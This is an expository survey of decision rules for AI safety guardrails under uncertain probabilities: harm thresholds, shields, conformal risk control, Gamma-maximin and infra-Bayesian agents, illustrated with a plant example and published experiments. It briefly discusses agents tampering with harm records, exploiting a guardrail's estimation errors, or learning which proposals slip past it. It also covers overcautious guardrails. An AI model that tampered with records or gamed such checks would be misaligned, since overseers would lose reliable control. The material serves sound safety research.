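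Suppose the four theories in the table each started with a prior of 0.25, and the designer accepts a δ of 5%. Then α must be below 0.0125. An α of 0.01 gives an upper probability of 0.9. An α of 0.1 gives a much lower upper probability, 0.004, but it would require a δ of more than 40%, so that figure comes with hardly any guarantee. Bengio and colleagues also derive a bound that doesn't use the set. It divides the largest number in the last column of the table by δ times the prior of the true theory. The result is 0.96 in this example, but it can exceed 1 in others, where the bound is useless.

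The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so she doesn't know its prior either. She has to assume a minimum for that prior, and with many theories the minimum is tiny. If there are a million theories with equal priors and δ is 1%, α must be below one in a hundred million. A theory with a posterior that small could then block an action on its own.

Bengio and colleagues also show what can happen when the collection doesn't contain the true theory. Their example amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only two theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings between the two false theories indefinitely, at times coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

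### The chance that the bound fails and the chance of harm

The designer has to choose both δ and the tolerance ε, which are easy to confuse because both are small probabilities of something going wrong. The first, δ, is the probability that misleading observations remove the true theory from the plausible set at some point. If that happens, the guardrail may permit an action whose true probability of harm is far above ε. Even if the true theory stays in the set, the guardrail can permit actions whose true probability of harm is as high as ε. At a tolerance of 1%, an action with a 1% probability of harm can pass, and it will cause harm about one time in a hundred even though the bound is correct.

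With a δ of 5% and a tolerance of 1%, the probability that the guardrail permits a given action and the action then causes harm is at most 6%. This is the sum of the 5% chance that the bound fails and the 1% chance of harm when it holds. The actual probability may be much lower, because an action can be harmless even if the bound fails.

The guarantee covers all steps at once, so δ applies once to the whole run, whereas the agent can incur a risk of up to ε with every action. Reducing δ requires a smaller α, which brings more theories into the set and can raise the upper probability of harm. A smaller ε makes the guardrail stricter by lowering the limit, without changing the upper probability.

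### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms, and learns about their rewards by trying them. Their bandit has ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on the list, and actual rewards vary randomly around this average. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponds to a theory, and the agent starts by treating them all as equally probable.

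An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but if a single reward is above a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the average reward they would expect from the best arm, so pulling an arm with that average causes an explosion half the time. The agent prefers arms that it expects to give high rewards, which are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this setup to imitate cases where something the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

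The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with different tolerances. The first used the maximum probability of harm over the plausible theories, with several values of α. The second used the single cautious theory from the case of independent observations, although the observations here were not independent. The third used the posterior predictive probability. The fourth used the true theory, to show what a guardrail could achieve if it knew the true probability of harm.

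The cheating guardrail prevented almost all deaths when the tolerance was small enough, but many agents still died at a tolerance of 10%. Bengio and colleagues point out that if every action has a 10% probability of harm, the probability of dying within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. Each of those actions would have passed the test, even with perfect estimates of harm. A tolerance that sounds moderate for a single action can therefore be too high for an agent that acts many times.

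The guardrail with the plausible set depended strongly on α. When α was close to 1, it seldom rejected anything, and agents often died. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a tolerance of 10% agents began to die so early that they lost reward too. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so agents rarely died but earned little reward. Raising the tolerance did not help much, because the maximum tended to be well above the true probability of harm. The guardrail with the single cautious theory was about as conservative.

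With middling values of α, the results were similar to those of the posterior predictive guardrail, sometimes better and sometimes worse. That guardrail had no deaths at small tolerances and frequent deaths at larger ones, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail. It also had an advantage it would seldom have in practice, because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. This made the averaged probabilities correct on average by construction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how averaging compares with taking a maximum when the prior is badly wrong, and that possibility is the main reason to use a maximum.

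The middling values of α also had no guarantee behind them, because the true list has a prior of 1/1,024 and the guarantee is informative only when α is below about 0.001. Bengio and colleagues checked how well the bound held anyway, using an agent that chose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths. For larger values of α, the upper probability was above the true probability of harm much more often than the theory guaranteed. This result came from the less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For actions with a true probability of harm of 50%, the upper probability was usually too low when α was large.

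### Theories that the data cannot rule out

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem. They want a guardrail that neither underestimates harm nor hugely overestimates it, but they have no bound on how far the maximum can exceed the true probability, or on how much this hampers the agent. They note that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions.

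For example, suppose a false theory matches the true one except that it predicts that pressing a certain button is deadly. Until somebody presses the button, both theories assign the same probability to every observation, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. If the false theory is in the plausible set, the guardrail stops the agent from pressing the button, and the agent never gets the observation that would refute the theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. This would work for actions the mentor is able and willing to demonstrate.

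The persistence of such theories also has a benefit. Suppose the agent learns about harm from records it could tamper with. One theory predicts when harm *occurs*, and another predicts when the records *show* it. While the records are accurate, the data cannot separate the two theories, and nothing ensures that the first will end up with the higher posterior, so an average might give it little weight. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block even the first attempt. A designer cannot easily remove the deadly-button problem without losing this protection, because both come from keeping theories that the data have not tested.

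Bengio and colleagues expect that a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors and search for cautious theories, because exact calculation is infeasible for any realistic collection of theories. The network will make mistakes, and they ask how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to exploit those mistakes.

### A limit relative to abstaining

The 2026 guardrail described by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, has no credal set. It uses a single system, the Predictor, which its developers would train to estimate the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language. The question is whether to release the Predictor's answer to a query. The guardrail asks the Predictor how probable a specified harm is if the answer goes out, and how probable it is if the system abstains. It withholds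 the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{abstain}) \;\ge\; \text{limit}$$

Here logit *p* is the logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Subtracting the second term means the system isn't blamed for harm that would have been just as likely without its answer.

The difference in log-odds measures the relative increase in the odds of harm. If the limit is log 2, the rule permits an answer only if it less than doubles those odds compared with abstaining. When the probability of harm under abstention is one in a million, the answer may raise it to just under two in a million. When it is 10%, the answer may raise it to just over 18%. The rule allows an increase of eight percentage points in the second case but forbids an increase of one in a million in the first, whereas a limit on the probability itself would treat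 these cases quite differently.

A harmless baseline is a problem because a probability of zero has log-odds of minus infinity. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by setting a floor under all probabilities before taking logarithms, but the verdict can depend on the floor. In the plant example, waiting has an accident probability of 0. Suppose a predictor gave low pressure an accident probability of 0.8%. With a floor of 0.1%, the odds of an accident at low pressure would count as about 8 times the odds when waiting, and with a floor of 0.01%, about 80 times.

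With one posterior, a theory also counts only in proportion to its probability. In the four-theory example, theory D would add 0.009 to the estimate instead of raising it to 0.9. Doubts about what counts as harm are weighted in the same way, so a hazardous reading of an ambiguous instruction raises the estimate more when that reading is more plausible. The paper suggests setting the limit conservatively to allow for estimation errors. Its safety result concerns harm under the posterior, whereas the 2024 proposal's concerns harm under the true theory. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for the posterior to capture the relevant hazards.

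A second limit covers the whole deployment. It compares the log-odds of harm if the guarded system answers queries throughout with the log-odds if it always abstains. Answers that each pass the first limit could together exceed the second. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must therefore check or assume separately that the system meets the second limit, for example by dividing a total risk budget among the answers when the deployment has a fixed length.

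The guardrail also fails if the Predictor systematically underestimates harm. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor whose guarded deployment breaks the second limit. The bound is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. In one illustration, a chatbot can do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Errors with a common cause would be far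 more likely to occur together, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the figure is only illustrative. They also acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

### A limit relative to the safest action

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, call their guardrails *shields*. A shield uses a model of how likely each action is to move the agent from one state to another. Classical shields block every action that could lead to a bad state, however small the probability. Probabilistic shields allow some risk. In the version introduced by *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the amount depends on the alternatives. For each action, the shield calculates the probability of avoiding harm if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It permits the action if this probability is at least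 a fraction λ of the highest one available in that state. The value of λ ranges from 0, which permits every action, to 1, which permits only the safest.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) compares this relative limit with an absolute limit on the same probability. Suppose the safest action in some state avoids harm with probability 0.75. An absolute limit of 0.6 permits only actions that avoid harm with probability at least 0.6, while a relative limit with a λ of 0.6 permits those with probability at least 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The relative limit is therefore more lenient in states where the agent is already in danger. It also always permits at least one action, which an absolute limit may not.

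In the plant example, a λ of 0.99 gives the same verdicts as a tolerance of 1%, because waiting is certain to avoid an accident. The verdicts differ if the operator cannot wait and must choose between normal and full pressure. Calculated from the upper probabilities of harm, the probability of avoiding an accident is 98% at normal pressure and 90% at full pressure. The relative limit is 0.99 × 98%, or about 97%, so normal pressure passes, whereas the threshold rule forbids both.

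An agent can stay within the limit at every step and still be almost certain to cause harm. Cano Córdoba shows this with an example in which one action is fairly safe and ends the danger, while another is riskier and, if it causes no harm, returns the agent to where it started. Suppose the first causes harm with probability 1% and the second with probability 5%. If the agent takes the first action next time, the second avoids harm with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, so a λ of 0.9 easily permits it. But an agent that chooses the second action every time will eventually cause harm, because it never takes the safer action that the calculation assumes will follow. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee an overall limit on harm and be maximally permissive.

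*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the rule most similar to the threshold rule. It addresses agents that learn from a fixed set of past data without experimenting. The data do not determine the model's probabilities exactly, so the shield uses an interval for each one, and these intervals define a credal set. For each action, the shield calculates the highest probability of violating the safety requirement that the intervals allow, and it blocks the action if this probability is above an absolute limit. Like other shields of this kind, it ignores the risk the agent took before reaching its current state.

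### A limit on the average

Conformal risk control, the method behind the 2026 guardrail CORA, needs a score that tends to be higher for riskier actions and a record of which past actions were harmful, but not a model of the world. The designer chooses a cut-off, and the guardrail permits actions that score below it.

Suppose the record contains 999 actions and the tolerance is 1%. The designer sets the highest cut-off that would have let through at most nine harmful actions. If the next action comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to occupy any position among the 1,000. At most ten of the 1,000 could be both harmful and below a cut-off chosen this way, so the probability that the next action passes and causes harm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds even if the score is crude; a poor score only makes the guardrail block more harmless actions.

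This 1% is an average over everything the agent proposes. Suppose 98% of proposed actions are harmless, 2% have a 50% probability of harm, and the guardrail lets them all through. The average is 1%, so the guardrail meets its target. The threshold rule would block the dangerous 2% if the credal set contained the true distribution. A company responsible for its total number of accidents might be satisfied with the average, but the people exposed to the dangerous actions have less reason to be. The average also applies only while new actions resemble the recorded ones, and an agent that learns which proposals get past the guardrail may soon propose different ones.

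### After a refusal

A refusal prevents harm only if what happens instead is safer. In the bandit experiment, the guardrail removed the arms it rejected and the agent chose among the rest. If no arms were left, the episode ended. Ending an episode is harmless in a simulation, but an agent driving a car on a motorway cannot safely just stop acting.

The 2026 Predictor can decline to make a prediction by returning a special symbol, which can trigger a fallback procedure. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative option, and say that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need a separate analysis. If the guardrail supervises an agent, the designers have to supply a default action that is conservative in that situation. Conformal risk control also leaves the choice of default action to the designer. It counts a blocked action as harmless, so its average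 omits any harm caused by the refusal.

Shields usually give the agent another action to take. Some offer it a list of permitted actions, and others replace a blocked action with a permitted one. Cano Córdoba recommends taking the safest action if none meets an absolute limit. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also permits actions whose probability of avoiding harm is within a fixed margin of the safest action's, and the robust shield for offline learning has a similar fallback. With a margin of one percentage point, an operator who had to choose between normal and full pressure would run the plant at normal pressure, with an upper accident probability of 2%, twice the tolerance. A shield should therefore record each use of this fallback, or its users may believe that every action it allowed was within the limit.

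## Gamma-maximin and the worst expected outcome

A limit on harm can rule out every option, which is why shields need a fallback. Gamma-maximin doesn't need one, because it ranks the options by their lowest expected utility across the credal set and selects one at the top:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } \; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)]$$

*u*(*a*) is the utility of whatever outcome the action leads to, and E with subscript P is its average under the distribution P. The infimum (inf), the counterpart of the supremum, is the minimum if there is one. The name Gamma-maximin comes from statistics, where Γ often stands for the set of distributions. Statisticians who count losses instead of utilities call the same rule Gamma-minimax.

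### Verdicts on the plant

At the plant with the doubtful valve, every risky option has its lowest expected utility when the fault probability is 20%. Its lower expected utility is therefore its benefit minus its upper probability of harm times the utility lost in an accident.

| Option | Certain benefit | Upper probability of harm | Lower expected utility if an accident costs 5,000 | Lower expected utility if an accident costs 500 |
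|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low pressure | 10 | 0.8% | −30 | 6 |
| Normal pressure | 30 | 2% | −70 | 20 |
| Full pressure | 100 | 10% | −400 | 50 |

Under Gamma-maximin, the operator waits if an accident costs 5,000 and runs the plant at full pressure if it costs 500. The threshold rule with a tolerance of 1% permits low pressure and forbids full pressure at either cost, so it is more lenient than Gamma-maximin when an accident costs 5,000 and stricter when it costs 500.

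If the operator had to choose between normal and full pressure at an accident cost of 5,000, Gamma-maximin would select normal pressure, because its worst expected outcome is −70, compared with −400 for full pressure. The threshold rule forbids both. With infinitely many options there may be no best one, for example if the benefit keeps rising as the pressure approaches a value that the operator cannot reach. Troffaes gives a technical condition, compactness, that excludes such cases.

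### The argument from ambiguity

The best-known argument for the rule starts from an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. One urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls. A second urn contains 100 black and red balls in unknown proportion. A person wins $100 if she correctly names the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability of drawing black from the second urn can explain this preference. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on black must think that black has a probability below one half in the second, and the same reasoning applies to red, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

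Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that the person has too little information about the second urn to settle on one probability, so she considers a set of them and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. If every proportion of balls is plausible, the lowest probability of winning a bet on the second urn is 0%, compared with 50% for the first.

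The paper then identifies the preferences that fit this rule. Several of its conditions are standard, such as that the person can compare any two options, that her preferences are transitive, and that she never prefers an option that is worse whatever the facts are. The more distinctive conditions concern hedging. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn. She now has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, although either bet alone might have had no chance of winning. *Uncertainty aversion* requires that if two options are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either.

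Ordinary expected utility theory rules this out, because it requires a person's preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Mixing "black" with "red" gives her the coin toss, but mixing "red" with "red" just gives her "red", which she likes less. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the requirement only for third options whose value is the same whatever the facts, because these cannot serve as a hedge. They call this weaker requirement *certainty-independence*.

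In a theorem published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that a person meets these conditions if and only if she acts as a Gamma-maximiner. That is, there are a utility function and a closed, convex set of distributions such that she always prefers the option with the higher minimum expected utility over that set. Unless she is indifferent between all options, her preferences determine the set uniquely.

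So a person who finds the conditions reasonable has a reason to look at the minimum rather than some other summary of the set. However, the theorem derives the set from her preferences, not from the evidence, so a timid operator and a bold one could read the same inspection records and act on different sets. To get advice from the theorem, the operator has to add the assumption that her set should be the range the evidence supports, here 2% to 20%. Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow for this reading. If the set consists of the possible distributions in a statistical problem, their conditions lead to Abraham Wald's minimax criterion. Wald wrote in 1950 that this criterion seemed generally reasonable when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it.

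### The price implied by a tolerance

The two rules are most alike when utility depends only on harm. If an accident has a utility of −1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, an option's lower expected utility is minus its upper probability of harm. Gamma-maximin then minimises that upper probability, as Roy's investor did, so the operator waits. The threshold rule instead accepts any option whose upper probability of harm is below ε.

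When benefits count too, a tolerance works like a penalty on harm if the benefits are certain and the operator may randomise. Suppose she tosses a coin, waits on heads and runs the plant at normal pressure on tails. Before the toss, the upper probability of an accident is half of 2%, which equals the tolerance of 1%. The expected benefit is half of 30, or 15, which is more than the 10 from low pressure.

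No other lottery within the limit does better. To see why, let *b* be an option's benefit, *h* its upper probability of harm and λ any price that is not negative. If the option is within the limit, ε − *h* is at least 0, so

$$b \;\le\; b + \lambda(\varepsilon - h)$$

With λ = 1,500 and ε = 1%, the right-hand side is 15 for waiting, 13 for low pressure, 15 for normal pressure and −35 for full pressure. For a lottery, it is the average of these figures, so it cannot exceed 15, and the half-and-half lottery reaches 15.

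The figure of 1,500 is also the rate at which expected benefit rises as the limit is loosened. If ε rises from 1% to 1.1%, the operator can run at normal pressure 55% of the time, and her expected benefit rises from 15 to 16.5, a gain of 1.5 for an extra 0.001 of harm probability. The rate stays at 1,500 until ε reaches 2%. From 2% to 10%, she mixes normal with full pressure and the rate is 875, and raising ε above 10% adds no further benefit.

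Gamma-maximin uses the stated cost of an accident instead of this price, so comparing the two shows whether the limit is too strict or too lax by Gamma-maximin's standard.

| Cost of an accident | Gamma-maximin's choice | Tolerance that leads to the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1,500 | Wait | 0 |
| Between 875 and 1,500 | Normal pressure | 2% |
| Below 875 | Full pressure | 10% or more |

If an accident costs 5,000, the 1% limit is too lax. It lets the operator take risks for a gain of less than a third of their worst-case expected cost, and the lottery's lower expected utility is 15 − 50 = −35. If an accident costs 500, the limit is too strict, because the lottery is worth 15 − 5 = 10 and full pressure is worth 50. No accident cost makes 1% the only right limit, since even at exactly 1,500 every limit up to 2% is equally good.

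All this depends on the operator choosing by coin toss. People living near the plant may reasonably object that, once the coin has landed on tails, she is running the plant at an upper probability of 2%. If the limit applies to what she actually does, the lottery is not permitted, and low pressure is the most productive option left. Gamma-maximin never chooses low pressure, whatever the cost of an accident, because low pressure is worse than waiting if that cost is above 1,250 and worse than normal pressure if it is below about 1,667.

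When benefits are uncertain, the operator may also be unable to find the lower expected utility by subtracting a price times the upper probability of harm. If the plant's income depended on demand, for example, the distribution with the lowest expected profit might not be the one with the highest probability of an accident.

An operator who ranks every permitted option above every forbidden one also violates continuity, one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's standard conditions. She prefers the half-and-half lottery to low pressure, and low pressure to full pressure. Continuity requires that she still prefer the lottery to low pressure when some small enough chance of full pressure is mixed into it. But the lottery is exactly at the limit, so adding any chance of full pressure makes it forbidden. Defenders of Gamma-maximin consider this a flaw, since an arbitrarily small change in risk outweighs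 a definite loss of benefit. Any sharp limit has this effect, and a regulator may accept it in order to have a rule that inspectors can check.

### One distribution decides

Critics object that the rule lets a single extreme distribution determine the choice. With an accident cost of 5,000, the operator waits because of the expected utility of full pressure at a fault probability of 20%. If the true probability is 2%, full pressure has an expected utility of 50, which she gives up by waiting. She would also wait if 99 experts out of 100 estimated the probability at 2% and only one estimated it at 20%.

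A defender of gamma-maximin can reply that if the lone expert isn't credible, 20% doesn't belong in the credal set. This is fair, but the choice then depends heavily on which probabilities the operator includes in the set, and gamma-maximin has no method for choosing them. The threshold rule has the same weakness, so the objection is a reason to consider averaging, but not to prefer a harm limit.

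Gamma-maximin can even select an option that isn't best under any probability distribution. In Troffaes's example of a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, it selects a bet that pays 2.35 either way. But a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads has a higher expected gain if the probability of heads is below about 41%, and a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails has a higher expected gain if that probability is above 35%. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two bets is better than the selected one whatever the probability.

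Randomising solves this problem. If the gambler takes the bet on tails with probability one-fifth and the other with probability four-fifths, she expects 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. This is more than 2.35, and it equals the highest expected value among the six bets when heads has a probability of 40%. Her lottery is therefore best under one of the plausible distributions.

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, treat such problems as a zero-sum game between a decision-maker and Nature, who picks a distribution from the set. Both move at the same time. Under broad conditions the game has an equilibrium, in which the decision-maker's Gamma-minimax choice is also her best reply to Nature's distribution. Nature picks 40% in the coin example and 20% at the plant, so Gamma-maximin at the plant leads to the same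 choice as ordinary expected utility with the 20% figure. The result assumes that Nature's choice does not depend on the decision-maker's action. A lottery does not protect her against an opponent who sees its outcome before moving.

Grünwald and Dawid are neutral on whether anyone should use the rule. They note that Gamma-minimax, like every minimax method, has problems, and refer readers to James Berger's 1985 textbook on statistical decision theory. One problem, which appears only over time, is that the rule can lead a decision-maker to refuse free information.

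### Putting a number on harm

Gamma-maximin requires a utility for harm on the same scale as the benefits, so the operator faces the same difficulty as an electricity company that has to put a price on blackouts.

Defenders answer that a limit also implies a rate for trading benefit against harm, but leaves it unstated. An operator who uses the whole tolerance of 1% at the plant gives up benefit at a rate of 1,500 per unit of harm probability. At another plant, the same tolerance might imply a rate of 50 or 50,000. If the harms are equally bad, a company that owns both plants could tighten the limit at one and relax it at the other, and get more benefit with no more expected accidents under the worst distribution.

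The number can often be rough, too. The operator doesn't have to decide whether an accident costs 5,000 or 50,000, because she waits in either case. She needs a more precise figure only if the cost might be near 875 or 1,500. This reply works less well when the benefits are very large. If full pressure brought 10,000 instead of 100, Gamma-maximin would choose it at any accident cost below about 100,000, and whoever estimated the cost would in effect decide whether the plant ran.

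### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The designers of an AI agent that learns from rewards have already supplied a kind of utility. They may find it harder to define the harm event, since they cannot list everything that might go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) therefore uses a version of Gamma-maximin in an idealised agent meant to avoid failures nobody has specified.

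The agent starts with a countable collection of models of its environment and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it selects models, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest, with later rewards counting for less. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic. With posteriors of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, as in the example of the four theories, a β of 0.9 keeps the first two models, and a β of 0.97 adds the third.

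Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, because some model in its set may predict a bad result. Cohen and Hutter report Gaskett's 2003 finding that agents perform worse when they always assume the worst possible return.

Their remedy is a mentor, such as a human, who can act in the agent's place. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls towards zero.

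The safety result covers events that have never happened before. The designers choose a suitable collection of models and a class of events, with a limit on how complex the events are to describe. For any event in the class, they can then set β high enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, the agent will never cause that event unless the mentor has caused it first. As with the deadly button, a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids the event because its set still includes an untested model that predicts no reward ever again once the event happens.

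This protection applies to any unprecedented event, so the agent also avoids unprecedented successes unless the mentor achieves them first. It doesn't cover harms that the mentor has already caused. The proofs assume that the true environment is among the models, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the exact calculations are intractable.

Later work drops the minimum over models. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward but believes that rewards could be as low as −L, although real rewards are all between 0 and 1. With L = 1,000, a new plan with a 1% probability of leading permanently to −L is worth about −9, so an agent used to rewards near 1 avoids it. If the agent's best plan is worth −1 or less, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a similar safety result, and describe the 2020 bound as looser because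 it also depends on how complex the environment is. Their agent's caution comes from a very large imagined loss under a single averaged prior, so it isn't a Gamma-maximiner.

### Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, combines averaging with Gamma-maximin. An agent averages over the uncertainties for which it has reasonable probabilities and takes the minimum over those for which it has none. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the state does not change.

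The agent stores a set of evaluators. Each gives a plan with total reward *f* the value

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and *b* is a fixed amount. The agent chooses the plan whose lowest value is highest. After an observation, an ordinary Bayesian discards the possibilities that did not occur. This agent instead adds to *b* the reward that the plan would have earned in them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original assessment. If the set has only one evaluator, the method reduces to Bayesian updating, and in the paper's tests its results then coincided exactly with a Bayesian agent's.

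In one experiment, the agent chooses between two arms with unknown chances of a reward of 1. The chance is between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second, and may change at every step, even in response to what the agent does. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm risks an average of 0.3. But as Aryal and colleagues say, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, so the infra-Bayesian agent only has an advantage over Bayesian agents with badly chosen priors.

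Their trap experiment is more informative. One arm pays 1 with probability 70% and the other with probability 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that sometimes gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which arm is better but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

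| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 means it pulled the worse arm 99 times. It had learned which arm gave the higher reward but avoided that arm because it might contain a trap.

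How much the result favours the worst case depends on how wrong a prior is likely to be. The regrets imply that each pull of a trapped arm loses 9.6 on average, and that about 1% of such pulls end in catastrophe. A Bayesian who knows which arm has the higher reward will therefore avoid it if she gives a risky world a probability above 4%. The prior of 1% was too low, but a prior of 5%, still far from the true 99%, would have kept her away. Because the catastrophe rate is about 1%, a threshold rule with a tolerance of 1% would allow the trapped arm on every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the arm only because of the size of the loss, which the threshold rule ignores.

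Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box according to what it expects the agent to choose. The agent found the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. But it knew the rewards and the accuracy in advance, so the test provides little evidence about caution under uncertainty. The method so far handles only small sets of hypotheses and a finite number of outcomes, and the researchers leave decisions that unfold over several steps to future work.

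## E-admissibility and maximality

Gamma-maximin selects an option however little the operator knows about her valve. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley thought that if the evidence doesn't settle which option is best, a choice rule should exclude only the options that nobody could defend. They disagreed about which options those are. Levi proposed E-admissibility in 1974, and Walley argued for maximality in a 1991 book. Both rules are still in use, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists them with Gamma-maximin as the principal rules for acting on a credal set.

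### The case for leaving a choice open

Traditional Bayesians hold that a rational person is committed to one probability for each event, even if she can't say exactly what it is. *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi, 1999) distinguishes this imprecision from indeterminacy, where a person knows her own mind but has no good reason to settle on one distribution. She may then calculate expected utilities with any distribution in her credal set, which contains those she hasn't ruled out. An option is *E-admissible* if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in this set. Expected utility gives her no reason to reject an E-admissible option, but she should reject any other, just as she shouldn't judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible.

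In Walley's argument, as *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) explains, a person can have different buying and selling prices for the same gamble and be undecided at any price in between. Suppose an accident at the plant costs 5,000 and the operator is comparing normal pressure with waiting. Depending on the fault probability, the expected utility of normal pressure is anywhere from 70 below that of waiting to 20 above it. She would want a payment of 70 to be sure that switching from waiting to normal pressure was no loss, and 20 to be sure of the same when switching from normal pressure to waiting. She would not pay to switch in either direction, so she has no definite preference.

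On this view, she prefers one option to another only if she would pay something to have it instead, which requires it to have a higher expected utility under every distribution. An option is *maximal* if there is no single alternative she prefers to it.

In symbols, the two definitions differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every":

$$\begin{aligned} a \text{ is E-admissible:} \quad & \text{there is a } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ such that, for every option } b, \;\; \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[u(b)] \\ a \text{ is maximal:} \quad & \text{for every option } b, \text{ there is a } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ such that } \;\; \mathbb{E}_P[u(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[u(b)] \end{aligned}$$

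An option is E-admissible if there is a single distribution under which it does at least as well as every rival. It is maximal if, for each rival, there is some distribution under which it does at least as well as that rival, and this distribution may differ between rivals. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal, because the same distribution can be used for every rival. The reverse doesn't hold, as the plant example below shows.

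A person who uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one cannot be exploited through a finite series of bets that together guarantee a loss, provided she bets only when her rule selects the bet and rejects not betting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove this in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. If the bets together lose money whatever happens, their total expected value is negative under any distribution in her set. At least one of them must then have a negative expected value under that distribution, and none of the three rules would have told her to take that bet instead of not betting.

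### Verdicts on the plant

With an accident cost of 5,000, the options compare as follows, where *q* is the fault probability.

| Option | Expected utility | Fault probabilities at which it is best | E-admissible | Maximal | Threshold rule at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 6% to 20% | yes | yes | permit |
| Low pressure | 10 − 200*q* | none | no | yes | permit |
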